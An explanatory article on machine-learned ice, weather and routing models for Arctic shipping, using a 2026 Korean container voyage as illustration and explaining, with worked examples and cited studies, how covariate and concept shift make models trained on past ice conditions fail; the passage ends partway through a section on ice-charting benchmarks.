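# Ship navigation models trained on past Arctic conditions, and how they fail as the Arctic changes

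## How ships use learned models to cross Arctic waters

Ice, wind and waves in the Arctic Ocean change from day to day, so ships' crews depend on maps and forecasts of them to find a way through. Some of those maps and forecasts now come from learned models, which are computer programs that developers adjust until their answers come close to the known outcomes of many past cases. Physics-based models instead compute the future from equations of motion and heat. Both kinds need accurate data on current conditions, but a learned model also depends on the future resembling the past from which it learned, and the Arctic has changed a good deal since the satellite record of its ice began in the late 1970s.

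The Northern Sea Route is the shipping lane along Russia's Arctic coast. It makes up most of the Northeast Passage, which runs for about 5,600 kilometres from the Bering Sea to the Barents Sea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's first Arctic container voyage ends*. Ordinary cargo ships can use it only from July to October. The voyage from Busan in South Korea to Rotterdam is about 13,000 kilometres by this route, compared with about 20,000 through the Suez Canal. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, manages the route, issues permits and can send icebreakers.

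Arctic shipping has grown. PAME, the Arctic Council's working group on the marine environment, counted 1,298 different ships in 2013 and 1,812 in 2025 in the Arctic waters covered by the Polar Code, the international safety and environmental rules for polar shipping. The distance they sailed nearly doubled, from 6.1 to 11.9 million nautical miles. Much of this has little to do with trade between Asia and Europe. Fishing vessels made up 40 per cent of the 2025 total, and in MarineLink's *Arctic Shipping Increased to Record High in 2025* (2026) the PAME official who runs the count named mining and gas extraction as perhaps the most prominent cause of the growth. Container ships made only 15 transits of the Northern Sea Route in 2024 and 23 in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in The Maritime Executive's *China's Sea Legend Poised to Launch First Regular "Ice Silk Road" Service* (2026).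 In August 2026 Sea Legend, a Hong Kong company, launched a scheduled service from China to Europe, with weekly sailings planned until 3 October, and South Korea sent a container ship on a trial round trip.

### One summer voyage, link by link

The South Korean ship, the *PanStar Acro*, left Busan on 22 August 2026, entered the Arctic on 31 August, left it on 9 September and reached Felixstowe in Britain after 21 days, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Korean Containership Completes NSR Passage Arriving in UK in 21 Days*. It returned to Busan on 11 October, 50 days after setting out, according to Lee (2026) in the Reuters report *South Korea Completes Arctic-Europe Maritime Commercial Voyage*. The published accounts describe the crew's decisions but not their software, so this section uses the voyage to show the points at which a ship may use a learned model, whether or not this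 one did.

Whether ice is passable depends on the ship. Classification societies, which certify how ships are built and maintained, give a ship an ice class based on the ice its hull and machinery can withstand. According to The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Names First Boxship for Arctic Route to Europe* (2026), the South Korean government required PanStar to obtain an ice certificate before the voyage, and the company had the fifteen-year-old hull strengthened. A crew can compare the ship's ice class with the ice ahead using POLARIS, a risk index that the International Maritime Organization accepts for this purpose.

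That comparison requires a map of the ice, which is made from satellite data. Passive microwave sensors measure the microwave energy that the Earth emits. Sea ice emits more of it than open water, and microwaves pass through cloud, so these sensors can observe the ice in almost any weather (NASA, 2026, *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum*). Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes. They show much finer detail, but wind-roughened water can return an echo that looks like ice. Analysts at national ice services have long drawn ice charts by examining these images by eye. A learned mapping model, often trained with their past charts as examples, takes the images as input and assigns a value to each small patch of sea.

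The usual value is sea ice concentration, the share of a patch of sea surface that ice covers, from 0 to 100 per cent. The ice edge is the line where concentration crosses a threshold, usually 10 or 15 per cent. BELSPO's *Arctic Sea Ice Ties for 10th-Lowest on Record* (2025) explains that for NASA's figures on the total extent of Arctic ice, scientists divide the ocean into a grid and add up the squares with a concentration of at least 15 per cent. This leaves a fair amount of ice outside the edge. A 25-kilometre grid square, a common size for microwave data, covers 625 square kilometres. At a concentration of 10 per cent, it holds more than 60 square kilometres of ice but counts as open water under the 15 per cent threshold.

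Ice concentration also doesn't measure thickness, which matters at least as much to a hull. South Korea's research icebreaker *Araon* therefore went ahead of the *PanStar Acro* and spent about a month in the Chukchi and East Siberian seas. Its scientists estimated that most of the ice in the northern Chukchi Sea was under a metre thick in late July, and in mid-August they saw mainly thin ice with meltwater pools on top. 정 (2026), in *지구 가열화의 두 얼굴…해빙은 줄고 항로는 열리고 [지금은 기후위기]* reported on the day the *PanStar Acro* sailed that the Korea Polar Research Institute had released these findings for the trial voyage because satellite images alone could not show how thick or rotten the ice was.

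A map shows where the ice is now, but a ship that leaves Busan reaches the ice nine days later, so its owner also needs a forecast. How far ahead a forecast looks is called its lead time. Choosing a departure date requires a lead time of several weeks, choosing between two straits requires a few days, and changing course requires hours. The simplest forecast, called a persistence forecast, assumes that conditions will stay as last observed. It requires no calculation and is often hard to beat over a day or two, so a model is useful only if it is more accurate than persistence.

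IceNest, a research model from the South Korean university UNIST, forecasts daily ice concentration for the next 30 days. It combines the forecasts of several models, which use satellite data on 25-kilometre squares together with air temperature, sea surface temperature and wind. A conditional diffusion model, a kind of generative AI, then refines the result to 6.25-kilometre squares, using what it learned from past differences between the coarse forecasts and finer satellite observations. The UNIST team tested IceNest on the years 2020 to 2023, which it had kept out of the training data. In simulated voyages through the Northeast Passage, IceNest misjudged the first day on which a ship could get through by 4.5 days on average, against 10.75 days for GloSea, the UK Met Office's seasonal forecast model, as 정 (2026), in *북극해 '복병' 바다얼음, 30일 앞서 예측한다 [지금은 기후위기]*, reported. For the last passable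 day, IceNest's average error was 2.75 days and GloSea's was 3.5. Averages from only four seasons are uncertain, and the team cautions that a real voyage would also need forecasts of ice thickness, drift and waves.

The ice forecast depends on the weather forecast. In the Laptev Sea, the *PanStar Acro* met gusts of up to 40 knots. In such wind, drift ice comes at the hull faster than the ship is moving and the rudder barely controls the ship, the first officer told the Busan newspaper reporter 박 (2026), in *[단독] 북극해 통과해 유럽 닿은 팬스타 아크로호 "유빙 헤치고 강풍 버티며 운항"*. The crew cut the speed to a minimum and held the rudder hard over against the wind and current.

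A learned weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere (pressure, temperature, wind and moisture at many heights) and predicts its state a few hours later. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, until the forecast reaches as far ahead as needed. These models are usually trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. Forecasters need the reanalysis because Arctic weather stations and buoys are too sparse to train a model on their own. Where observations are few, the learned model is therefore trained partly on the physical model's output.

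Besides ice and weather, route planning has to account for the ship's own performance. A speed and fuel model predicts how fast the ship will go and how much fuel it will burn, based on its engine power, its draught (how deep the hull sits) and the wind, waves, current and ice along the way. Developers commonly fit such models to the logs of earlier voyages. PanStar had bought its ship only on 31 July and strengthened the hull just before departure, so the older logs are unlikely to contain much sailing in ice. To start a better record, a PanStar manager who had worked as an engineer for the Korean Register, the national classification society, sailed on the trial and collected data on the engine in the cold, hull behaviour and fuel consumption. The trial was one round trip in one season, which is a small sample for such a model.

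A route program draws on all of these outputs. It typically divides the sea into cells, scores each cell for time, fuel and risk, and searches for the route with the lowest total. The search method is often ordinary mathematics, while the learned models supply the scores. The program produces a list of waypoints with a speed for each stretch. The captain of the *PanStar Acro* described the same trade-off between time and risk to 박. He had a schedule to keep, but in icy waters he also had to hold to a safe speed of about 12 knots, which he attributed to the Polar Code. *북극항로 시범선박, 북극해 통과…"영국으로 항해중"* (김, 2026) reported that the ship slowed down and left its planned route in the Chukchi Sea to avoid dense drift ice, and that it left the Arctic one to two days late.

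Lookout and collision avoidance come last, at a range of a few kilometres or less. A learned lookout system uses images from ordinary and heat-sensing cameras, usually with radar and the position signals that other ships broadcast, to list objects with their positions and movements. A collision-avoidance program uses that list to propose a change of course or speed. Ice is hard for both to handle because it broadcasts no signal, its movement isn't governed by traffic rules, and a low floe gives a weak radar echo among waves.

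Ships need a good lookout even when the ice forecast is good, because a forecast on 6.25-kilometre squares, let alone 25-kilometre ones, cannot show a single floe or the gap beside it. On 31 August, south of Wrangel Island, scattered ice blocked the way ahead of the *PanStar Acro*, and in the dark the crew could not make out the floes by eye or on radar. They stopped the engine and waited for daylight while the wind and current pushed the ship about, which left a zigzag in its track. Further west, in the Vilkitsky Strait, they slowed and steered around thick, hard pieces of ice that resembled fragments of icebergs.

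Most of this chain also depends on a satellite link, since the maps and forecasts come from shore. Staalesen (2026) reports in *Korea's historical Arctic voyage did not go all smoothly* that the link and the GPS signal failed now and then on the voyage, and that the cold caused trouble in the engine and fuel system. His source for these faults is a Russian social media channel on shipping, and South Korean officials spoke of no major problems, so the evidence for them is weaker than the crew's own account of the ice.

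### How much the ship does by itself

For a cargo ship in 2026, "semi-autonomous" mostly means that software advises a crew. An autopilot can hold a heading or follow a planned track while an officer watches, and a lookout system can raise an alarm and leave the manoeuvre to the crew. The *PanStar Acro* had a crew of 20, and its first officer came from the *Araon* because he knew polar waters. People decided to stop off Wrangel Island, to leave the planned route and to steer around the ice in the strait. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for ships that operate more autonomously.

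The China Meteorological Administration and the Silk Road Maritime Alliance launched a commercial weather navigation service for Arctic routes in September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out Weather Navigation Service to Aid Arctic Shipping*. The service uses data from China's Fengyun weather satellites and combines numerical forecasting with AI algorithms. It provides a 15-day sea ice forecast, updated daily, and tracks polar cyclones. All seven of Sea Legend's Arctic ships are to use it this season. Sea Legend's chief operating officer called its forecasts highly accurate, but he is a customer and gave no error figures. The service had also been running for little of a season when he praised it, since the two sides signed their agreement at a forum that ended on 9 September, the day Sea Legend's first ship of the season reached Britain.

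IceNest has made its voyages only in simulation. Another project is at an earlier stage. In autumn 2026, Inha University, the Korean Register and three large South Korean shipbuilders began work on a system that would calculate the force of the ice on a hull in real time and help the crew decide whether to push through or turn away. Existing programs for this calculation are too slow to use at sea, the professor leading the project said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean shipbuilders race to master Arctic ice-navigation technology*.

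### How the Arctic has changed

The sea ice that these models describe has retreated, but not at a steady rate. In 2026, Arctic sea ice reached its summer minimum of 4.6 million square kilometres on 12 September. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) estimates that the typical minimum is now 34 per cent below the average of the early 1980s. Most of that drop came before or around 2007. The 20 lowest minimums on record all fall in the 20 years from 2007 to 2026, but Thoman finds no significant trend within those years. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026) attributes part of the pause to greater cloud cover over the past decade, which kept sunlight from speeding up the melt.

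Because of this plateau, a model trained only on summers since 2007 has learned from September extents much like today's, while one trained on the whole record has also learned from years with far more ice. September extent is only one measure, though, and others have kept changing. The winter maximum of March 2026, 14.29 million square kilometres, tied with that of 2025 for the lowest in the 48-year satellite record, according to *Arctic sea ice record low maximum strikes again* (2026) from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC).

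The ice is also thinner and younger. The oldest and thickest ice has declined by more than 95 per cent since the 1980s, according to the US government's Arctic Report Card for 2025, cited in *Beyond Observation* (Jin, 2026). Models at the Danish Meteorological Institute estimate that the ice is less than two metres thick in most regions. They also estimate that total volume in March 2026 was the lowest on record, about 15 per cent below that of two years earlier, according to ICCI's *2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum Among Lowest on Record* (2026). These estimates are less certain than the satellite counts of extent, but they agree with the loss of old ice.

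Thin ice breaks more easily and drifts faster under the same wind, so a map of it goes out of date sooner. Jin describes the ice cover as more dynamic and lists drifting ice and stronger waves among the remaining hazards of the Northern Sea Route. The date of the autumn freeze also shifts, because water exposed to the sun for longer holds more heat and takes longer to freeze. That date determines how much new ice lies across the route of a ship returning in late September or October. 박 named the pace of freezing as one of the main unknowns of the *PanStar Acro*'s return leg.

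Ice can advance sharply in one sea even when the Arctic has less ice overall. In March 2026, when Arctic-wide ice tied its record low for the month, the ice edge in the Bering Sea moved south past St George Island for only the third time in the satellite record. Alaska Climate Research Center's *Arctic Sea Ice Extent* (2026) reports that ice covered nearly the whole Bering Sea shelf, and that floating ice briefly clogged False Pass, a channel through the Aleutian Islands, for the first time in 50 years. The National Weather Service (2026) recorded the pass as full of ice on 27 March. In KMXT's *Remarkable sea ice conditions in Bering Sea this winter* (2026), Thoman explained that persistent high pressure over the Bering Sea had steered storms and their mild south winds to the west. The same weather pattern kept ice from forming in Russian waters across the date line.

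## Why a model fitted to the past goes wrong when conditions change

Developers train a model by making its average error on past cases as small as possible. Each case pairs an input, x, with an outcome, y. For a model of ice drift, x might be the wind and the ice concentration in one grid square on one day, and y the distance the ice there moved by the next day. The model, f, turns x into a prediction, f(x), and a loss function, ℓ, scores how far that prediction is from y. With n past cases, the training program looks for the f that minimises

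(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum runs over all n cases. This average describes only the conditions from which the cases came. Let p(x, y) be the training distribution, meaning how often each combination of input and outcome occurred in the past record. Let q(x, y) be the deployment distribution, meaning how often each combination occurs where and when the ship uses the model. The expected errors under the two are

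training error = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy

deployment error = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx dy

Training makes a model's error on the training data small, but a ship's crew depends on its error in deployment. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's risk as this deployment error. The formulas for the two errors differ only in the distribution they use, p or q. If the two distributions match, a low training error over enough cases means a low deployment error. Statisticians call a difference between the two distributions a distribution shift.

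### What a low average error leaves open

Take some set of conditions B, say thin, broken ice in a strong wind, and let p(B) be its share of the training distribution. B contributes p(B) times the average error within B to the training error. No case has a negative error, so this contribution cannot exceed the total, and therefore

average error within B ≤ training error / p(B)

If the training error is 2 km a day and B makes up 1 per cent of the training cases, the average error within B could be as high as 200 km a day. Ice does not drift that fast, so the real figure would be lower, but the training error alone does not rule it out. If B rises to 30 per cent of cases in use, errors within B could contribute as much as 60 km a day to the deployment error. If B never occurred in the record, p(B) is zero and the inequality sets no limit on the error within B.

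These are worst cases. Models often do tolerably well in conditions that were rare in training, because similar conditions were common or because the true relation is simple. But a low past error isn't evidence that a model will do well in rare conditions. Rare cases also tend to come in clusters. One per cent of a seven-year daily record is about 25 days, and those may all belong to two or three storms.

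### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is the product of two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Either part can change. The first, p(x), is how often each input occurs, and the second, p(y | x), is how likely each outcome is for a given input.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the output still depends on the inputs in the same way, so q(y | x) equals p(y | x). For example, a model might predict a ship's speed from engine power, draught and wave height. Where ice retreats, the wind can build larger waves over the wider open water, so the ship may meet three-metre waves more often than it did when its old logs were recorded. A three-metre wave still slows the same hull by the same amount at the same draught and power. The model can therefore remain accurate if the logs contain enough high waves.

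In a concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). In the Arctic, for example, a wind that barely moved thick ice can push thin ice a long way. More data from the old period will not correct the resulting error. The inequality above doesn't cover concept shift, because it assumes that the average error within B is the same in training and in use. Both kinds of shift can occur together, and Fang and colleagues treat that combination as the most general and most difficult case.

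### Ice drift without ice thickness

The following numbers are illustrative. A model predicts ice drift from wind speed alone. In the training years the ice was thick and moved at 1 per cent of wind speed, so the model learned that ratio. The ice has since thinned and now moves at 2 per cent. In a wind of 15 metres per second, the model predicts a drift of 0.15 metres per second, or 13 km downwind in a day. The ice actually moves 26 km. The 13 km error is about twice the width of IceNest's forecast squares.

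A wind of 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, also occurred in the training years, so a program that checks for unusual inputs would not flag it. A larger or more elaborate model wouldn't help, because wind speed alone doesn't determine whether the distance is 13 km or 26 km.

Adding thickness as an input changes the problem. Let v be the wind speed, h the ice thickness and d the drift. Then

p(d | v) = ∫ p(d | v, h) p(h | v) dh

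The term p(d | v, h) describes how ice of a given thickness responds to a given wind, and it stays the same in the example. The term p(h | v), the distribution of ice thickness for a given wind, changes as the ice thins. A model without thickness as an input averages over this distribution, so its relation between wind and drift becomes outdated. A model with both inputs learns p(d | v, h), which still holds. For that model, only the input distribution p(v, h) has changed, so the concept shift has become a covariate shift.

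Adding ice thickness as an input has two advantages. A program or an officer can notice thin ice in the inputs, and the model can learn from old cases of thin ice. Suppose 10 per cent of the old cases had thin ice. A wind-only model trained to minimise squared error would learn the average ratio of 1.1 per cent, which is wrong for both kinds of ice. A model that includes thickness can learn 1 per cent for thick ice and 2 per cent for thin ice. If the old record contains no thin ice, though, the model with thickness has to extrapolate and may do no better than the wind-only model. It also needs the thickness of the ice ahead, which is hard to get from satellite images alone.

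### How closely real ice follows the example

Measurements support the mechanism, but the change over time has been smaller than a doubling. In *Temporal and spatial change in the relationship between sea-ice motion and wind* (2020), Maeda, Kimura and Yamaguchi compared daily satellite measurements of ice motion from 2003 to 2017 with the geostrophic wind, which is calculated from air pressure and is usually stronger than the wind at the surface. In March, ice in the central Arctic moved at about 0.7 per cent of the geostrophic wind speed, while seasonal ice in the Bering Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk moved at up to about 2 per cent. They attribute the difference to internal stress, because thick, tightly packed floes press on one another and resist the wind. A wind-only model fitted in the central Arctic and used in the Bering Sea would therefore make an error much like the one in the example.

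The March ratio rose by 0.13 to 0.17 percentage points per decade in the three regions for which Maeda and colleagues calculated trends, or roughly a fifth of its starting value of 0.7 or 0.8 per cent. They found no clear trend in September, during the main shipping season, in the Laptev and East Siberian seas, which the Northern Sea Route crosses. At the highest latitudes, the September ratio rose until about 2010 and then declined slightly, which they think probably reflects a pause in the thinning of old ice there. This shift may therefore have affected a drift model for summer voyages along Russia less than one for the central Arctic, at least up to 2017.

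The 2 per cent in the example is a plausible value for loose ice. *How winds and ocean currents influence the drift of floating objects* (Wagner, Eisenman and colleagues, 2022) gives the speed of freely drifting floes, relative to the water, as 2 to 4 per cent of wind speed. Stronger wind doesn't seem to explain the long-term change. A research summary from the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States reports that the stress on the ocean surface under the ice rose between 1979 and 2012 without a significant increase in wind forcing, and attributes the rise entirely to thinner ice.

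Brunette, Tremblay and Newton (2022), in *A new state-dependent parameterization for the free drift of sea ice*, tested the effect of thickness by building a drift formula in which the response to wind depends on the thickness and concentration of the ice. Buoys on the ice sped up by 0.39 centimetres per second per decade between 1979 and 2019. The new formula gave an increase of 0.45, while a formula with a constant response gave a decrease of 0.09, even though it used the observed winds. Over four decades the buoys' trend adds up to about 1.3 km a day. This is much smaller than the 13 km in the example, but it is an average over calm and windy days and over the whole buoy record.

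Other properties of the ice besides thickness can also change unnoticed. Sumata, Granskog and Duarte (2025) describe an abrupt change in 2007 from thicker, deformed ice to thinner, more uniform ice with a smoother surface. Smoother ice gives the wind less to push against, which would partly offset the effect of thinning. A model that includes thickness but not roughness could therefore still face some concept shift. Developers also cannot simply extend the past trend. Drift has sped up in every season, but nearly all climate models project slower drift in summer, according to The Cryosphere's *Why is summertime Arctic sea ice drift speed projected to decrease?* (2024). The study it summarises attributes this to changes in the wind and in the tilt of the sea surface.

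### Reweighting old cases

When the old record includes some cases that resemble present conditions, developers can make those cases count for more in training. They multiply the loss on each case by the density ratio

r(x) = q(x) / p(x)

which is how common an input is now divided by how common it was in the record. An input that has become four times as common gets a weight of 4. Under covariate shift p(y | x) hasn't changed, so multiplying p(x, y) by r(x) gives q(x, y), and

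∫∫ r(x) ℓ(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx dy

According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), the weighted average of a model's loss on old cases is an unbiased estimate of its loss in the new conditions.

If 100 of the illustration's 1,000 old cases had thin ice and 80 per cent of the ice is now thin, each thin-ice case gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each thick-ice case a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Developers who know the ice thickness in the old cases can use these weights to train even a model that takes only wind as input. The weights raise its learned ratio from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent, which is the correct average for the new mixture but still wrong for any single floe. A model that takes thickness as an input and can fit both kinds of ice gains less from the weights, since it already has the right ratio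 for each.

Weighting the cases this way makes the result depend mostly on fewer of them. A common measure of the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 155 instead of 1,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 old cases had thin ice, each would need a weight of 80, and the effective number would fall to about 16. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that in such conditions the result can become overly sensitive to a few data points, or even one. One badly measured floe could then determine the drift ratio the model uses for most of the ice a ship meets.

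The method fails completely if the record contains no thin-ice cases, because the ratio would require division by zero and weighting cannot add missing cases. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted error equals the deployment error when the training data cover every condition that occurs in use. When the data do not, the weighted error is lower than the deployment error for every possible model, because it leaves out the unseen conditions. Developers would then be minimising a figure that underestimates the model's error in use.

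In a small experiment in the same paper, the training data fell in only two of four squares of a plane, while the test data fell in all four. Reweighting worked in one version and failed completely in the other. When the training data do not cover every square, success depends on whether the rule that fits the known squares also holds in the others. To address this, Fang and colleagues separate the new cases that resemble the old record from those that do not, and train directly on the latter. For ice drift, that requires measurements of how the new, thinner ice moved.

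Even with good coverage, developers do not know the density ratio in advance and have to estimate it from samples of old and new inputs. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) examines how errors in such estimates affect the weighted model. Recent inputs also describe last season, but the model will be used in the next one.

Reweighting the training data by the model's own inputs does not correct concept shift. In the original drift example, the distribution of wind speed has not changed, so every weight equals 1 and retraining produces the same model.

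### Why random test days hide the problem

Developers test a model on cases kept out of training, and how they choose those cases determines which error they measure. If they pick days at random from the whole record, the training and test cases come from the same distribution, so the test estimates the training error, however large the deployment error may be. In the drift example, the ratio of 1 per cent would fit random test days from the thick-ice years almost perfectly.

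Random selection can also inflate test scores when the data are daily, because ice cover usually changes little from one day to the next. If developers set aside a random 10 per cent of days for testing, there is an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the days before and after a given test day are both in the training set, and a 99 per cent chance that at least one is. A model can then score well by roughly copying a neighbouring day, which it cannot do on a real voyage because tomorrow's ice isn't in the record.

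In cross-validation, developers rotate the held-out part of the data until every case has served as a test. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this method gives biased results under covariate shift. Weighting the cases by density ratios corrects the bias, but still requires old cases that resemble the new ones.

In the better design, developers train the model on an earlier block of years and test it on a later one, preferably after a gap longer than ice conditions persist. They also have to keep the later years out of every preparatory step, such as choosing the model's size or scaling its inputs. Koo and Rahnemoonfar (2025), in *Prediction of Sea Ice Velocity and Concentration in the Arctic Ocean*, trained their models on 2009 to 2015 and tested them on 2016 to 2022, when the ice was sparser and moved faster.

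The models of Koo and Rahnemoonfar don't use ice thickness as an input, but they use the ice motion of the previous three days, along with concentration, wind and air temperature. Recent motion partly reflects how freely the ice responds to wind, so these models are less likely to go wrong when thickness changes than the wind-only model in the example. They also predict the next day's drift, which is easier to predict than drift a week ahead.

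A test on later years can still be too easy. Both halves of the 2009 to 2022 record come after the 2007 change that Sumata and colleagues describe, so this split doesn't show how well a model would perform after another change of that size. Training on years before 2007 and testing on later ones would be a harder test, but less representative of the conditions a model trained today will encounter in its first season. One unusual test year can also distort the result, so developers do better to repeat the test with several cut-off years.

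A model's error may be higher in later years because conditions no longer match its training data, or because thin, mobile ice is harder to predict, even for a model trained on plenty of it. To separate the two effects, developers need a second model, trained on the new conditions, to test on the same cases.

### Forty years between training and test

The longest interval between training and test comes from a study of rainfall and snowfall, not of ice. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, examined climate emulators, which are learned models that imitate all or part of a physics-based climate model at lower cost. The Oxford team began by measuring how far the atmosphere has shifted, using a global reanalysis from 1979 to 2025. It compared monthly averages of temperature, precipitation, moisture and the height of a pressure level between 1979–1988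 and later periods. One measure was the energy distance,

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are random months from the early period, Y and Y′ are random months from the later one, and E denotes an average. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The team then shuffled the months between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a distance. The later the period, the stronger the evidence of a shift.

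Next, the team set up 200 small neural networks of varying size and design to predict monthly precipitation at each grid point from air temperature, moisture and pressure-level height. It trained each design on all months of 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. It also trained the same designs on the cooler season of all years and tested them on the warmer one. If the designs that handled the change of season best also handled the change of climate best, developers could use the seasonal test in place of future data.

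In three of the four regions, a design's error in the seasonal test predicted its error in the climate test to a statistically significant degree. In the fourth, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues explain, the climate shift was too weak compared with the seasonal one to separate the designs, so their ranking was mostly noise. This failure is less serious because a developer's choice of design matters less where climate change barely separates the designs.

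The result is about how designs rank, so it helps a developer choose between them but doesn't give the size of the error to expect in a later decade. The four regions cover the tropics and middle latitudes, up to 60 degrees north and south, so none is Arctic. The networks also predicted monthly averages, but a ship needs forecasts for hours and days.

The team treats the change of season as a covariate shift, reasoning that the laws of physics are the same in summer and winter. That is true of the atmosphere as a whole, but a network with three inputs can still face a concept shift if a variable missing from its inputs changes with the season, as the wind-only drift model does. Testing a drift model across seasons may therefore help show whether it lacks inputs it will need as the ice thins. Maeda and colleagues found that ice responds most strongly to wind in August and September and least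 in February and March, so a model trained on March data that fails in September may be missing those inputs. Neither team tested this, and it would need a trial on Arctic data before anyone relied on it.

In a second experiment in *No Epoch Like the Present*, the team trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region of a ten-year climate simulation, and tested them on the other three seasons. They divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season, so that a season that was merely hard to predict would not count as a failure. A test on later years needs the same kind of comparison. For all seven network designs, this relative error generally grew with the energy distance between the training and test seasons. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, so distance accounted for less than a third of the variation. Some networks trained on another season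 did better than the one trained on the test season.

For one task, calculating the radiation that reaches the surface, the team also fitted a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers. The formula's relative error rose the least when the season changed, but it was the least accurate model within its training season. The team had also divided some networks into separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, giving each part only the relevant inputs. These networks lost less accuracy than the ordinary networks when the season changed, and they were considerably more accurate than the formula in their training season.

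## Reading the ice from satellites and from the ship

The ice concentration that goes into a drift or forecast model is an estimate. A program calculates it from microwave or radar signals, or an analyst judges it from images, and both can make errors when the surface of the ice changes. A model trained on those estimates learns the errors too.

### From microwave signal to ice concentration

A passive microwave sensor records brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off as much microwave energy as the surface does. Sea water is a poor emitter, so its brightness temperature is far below its real temperature. That of ice is much closer. Suppose, for illustration, that open water reads 180 kelvin (K) and solid ice 250 K. If ice covers a fraction C of a patch of sea, the patch reads

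T = 250 C + 180 (1 − C)

and a program can solve this for the concentration:

C = (T − 180) / (250 − 180)

A reading of 215 K then means 50 per cent ice. Real programs combine several frequencies to reduce the effects of weather and ice type, but they still compare each reading with reference values for water and ice.

In summer, meltwater collects in ponds on top of the ice, and a pond looks like open water to the sensor. If ponds cover 30 per cent of an unbroken sheet, the sensor measures 229 K and the formula gives a concentration of 70 per cent. New ice a few centimetres thick causes a similar error in autumn, because its brightness temperature lies between those of water and thick ice. If new ice covers the water completely and the sensor measures 215 K, the formula gives 50 per cent. The pond error is usually more dangerous, since the ice under a pond may be a metre thick. Both errors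 are examples of concept shift, because the same reading now corresponds to more ice than the reference values imply.

The choice of frequency also affects the resolution and certainty of an ice map. *MET-AICE v1.0* (Palerme, Röhrs and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method for AMSR2, a Japanese microwave sensor. The method first combines the 19 and 37 gigahertz channels into a map with a resolution of about 15 km. It then uses the 89 gigahertz channels to make a second map at about 5 km, which is less certain because the atmosphere is less transparent at that frequency. Finally, it adds the fine detail of the second map to the first. MET-AICE, a Norwegian forecast model, was trained on the resulting maps.

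Near a coast, the sensor measures land and sea together. Land has a higher brightness temperature than water, so the program may map ice where there is none. Palerme and colleagues therefore left out every point within 20 km of land when they checked forecasts against these maps. Such a check would entirely exclude straits less than 40 km wide, where ships have the least room to avoid ice.

### Radar images and ice charts

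In a radar image, rough ice usually looks bright and calm water dark, so wind-roughened water can look like ice, and smooth new ice can look like calm water. Melting ice can also resemble water, because wet snow absorbs much of the radar pulse and hides the ice beneath it. *Arctic-SAR* (Azad, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the echo varies with the angle of the beam, and that classes of ice differ widely in their physical properties and echoes, particularly during melt and freeze-up.

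Ice analysts deal with this ambiguity by comparing sources. According to Palerme and colleagues, analysts at the Norwegian ice service use radar images wherever they have them, then visible and infrared images, and passive microwave data only where nothing finer is available. They draw charts only on working days, so on a Monday morning the latest chart may date from Friday.

An analyst outlines areas of similar ice on the chart and records the concentration, ice types and floe sizes in each. A learned charting model predicts these values for every pixel, but its training labels are coarser than the images. In the data that Azad and colleagues used, an area gets an ice-type label only if one type makes up at least 65 per cent of its ice, and areas with no dominant type don't count towards training on ice type. Up to 35 per cent of the ice in an area labelled "thick first-year ice" may therefore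 be of other types.

Azad and colleagues matched 221 images from Sentinel-1, a European radar mission, with images of the same places from Canada's RADARSAT Constellation Mission, mostly over Baffin Bay and Davis Strait. They trained a U-Net, a network that labels each pixel using fine detail and the wider surroundings. Their best overall version combined the predictions of two networks, one for each mission. It accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in ice concentration and correctly labelled 93 per cent of open water and 89 per cent of thick first-year ice. But it mislabelled about 75 per cent of new ice and 91 per cent of old ice as thick first-year ice.

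A ship may take a needless detour if new ice is mistaken for thick ice. Mistaking old ice for first-year ice is more dangerous, because old ice has survived at least one summer and is usually thicker and harder. A crew that entered old ice into POLARIS as first-year ice would underestimate the risk. A map that shows only ice concentration would not reveal the mistake, since both types count as ice.

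Azad and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the scarcity of new and old ice in the data, and partly to the similarity of echoes from different ice types. The scarcity may get worse because, as old ice disappears, recent images contain fewer examples of it, and old ice can do the most damage to a hull.

### Charting a region or season absent from training

*IceBench* (Alkaee Taleghan, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested how well charting models work on ice from a region or season they weren't trained on. It used Sentinel-1 scenes from 2018 to 2021 with Canadian and Greenlandic ice charts, and grouped the 16 charting locations into four regions (East, West, Canadian Arctic and North) by how their ice changes over the year. The models were a U-Net and a DenseNet, which assigns one ice type to a whole patch of the image. Both also received other data, such as position, month, air temperature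 and microwave readings.

The team scored the models by F1, which combines the share of each ice type that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The U-Net scored about 85 per cent and the DenseNet about 92 per cent when trained on all regions and seasons.

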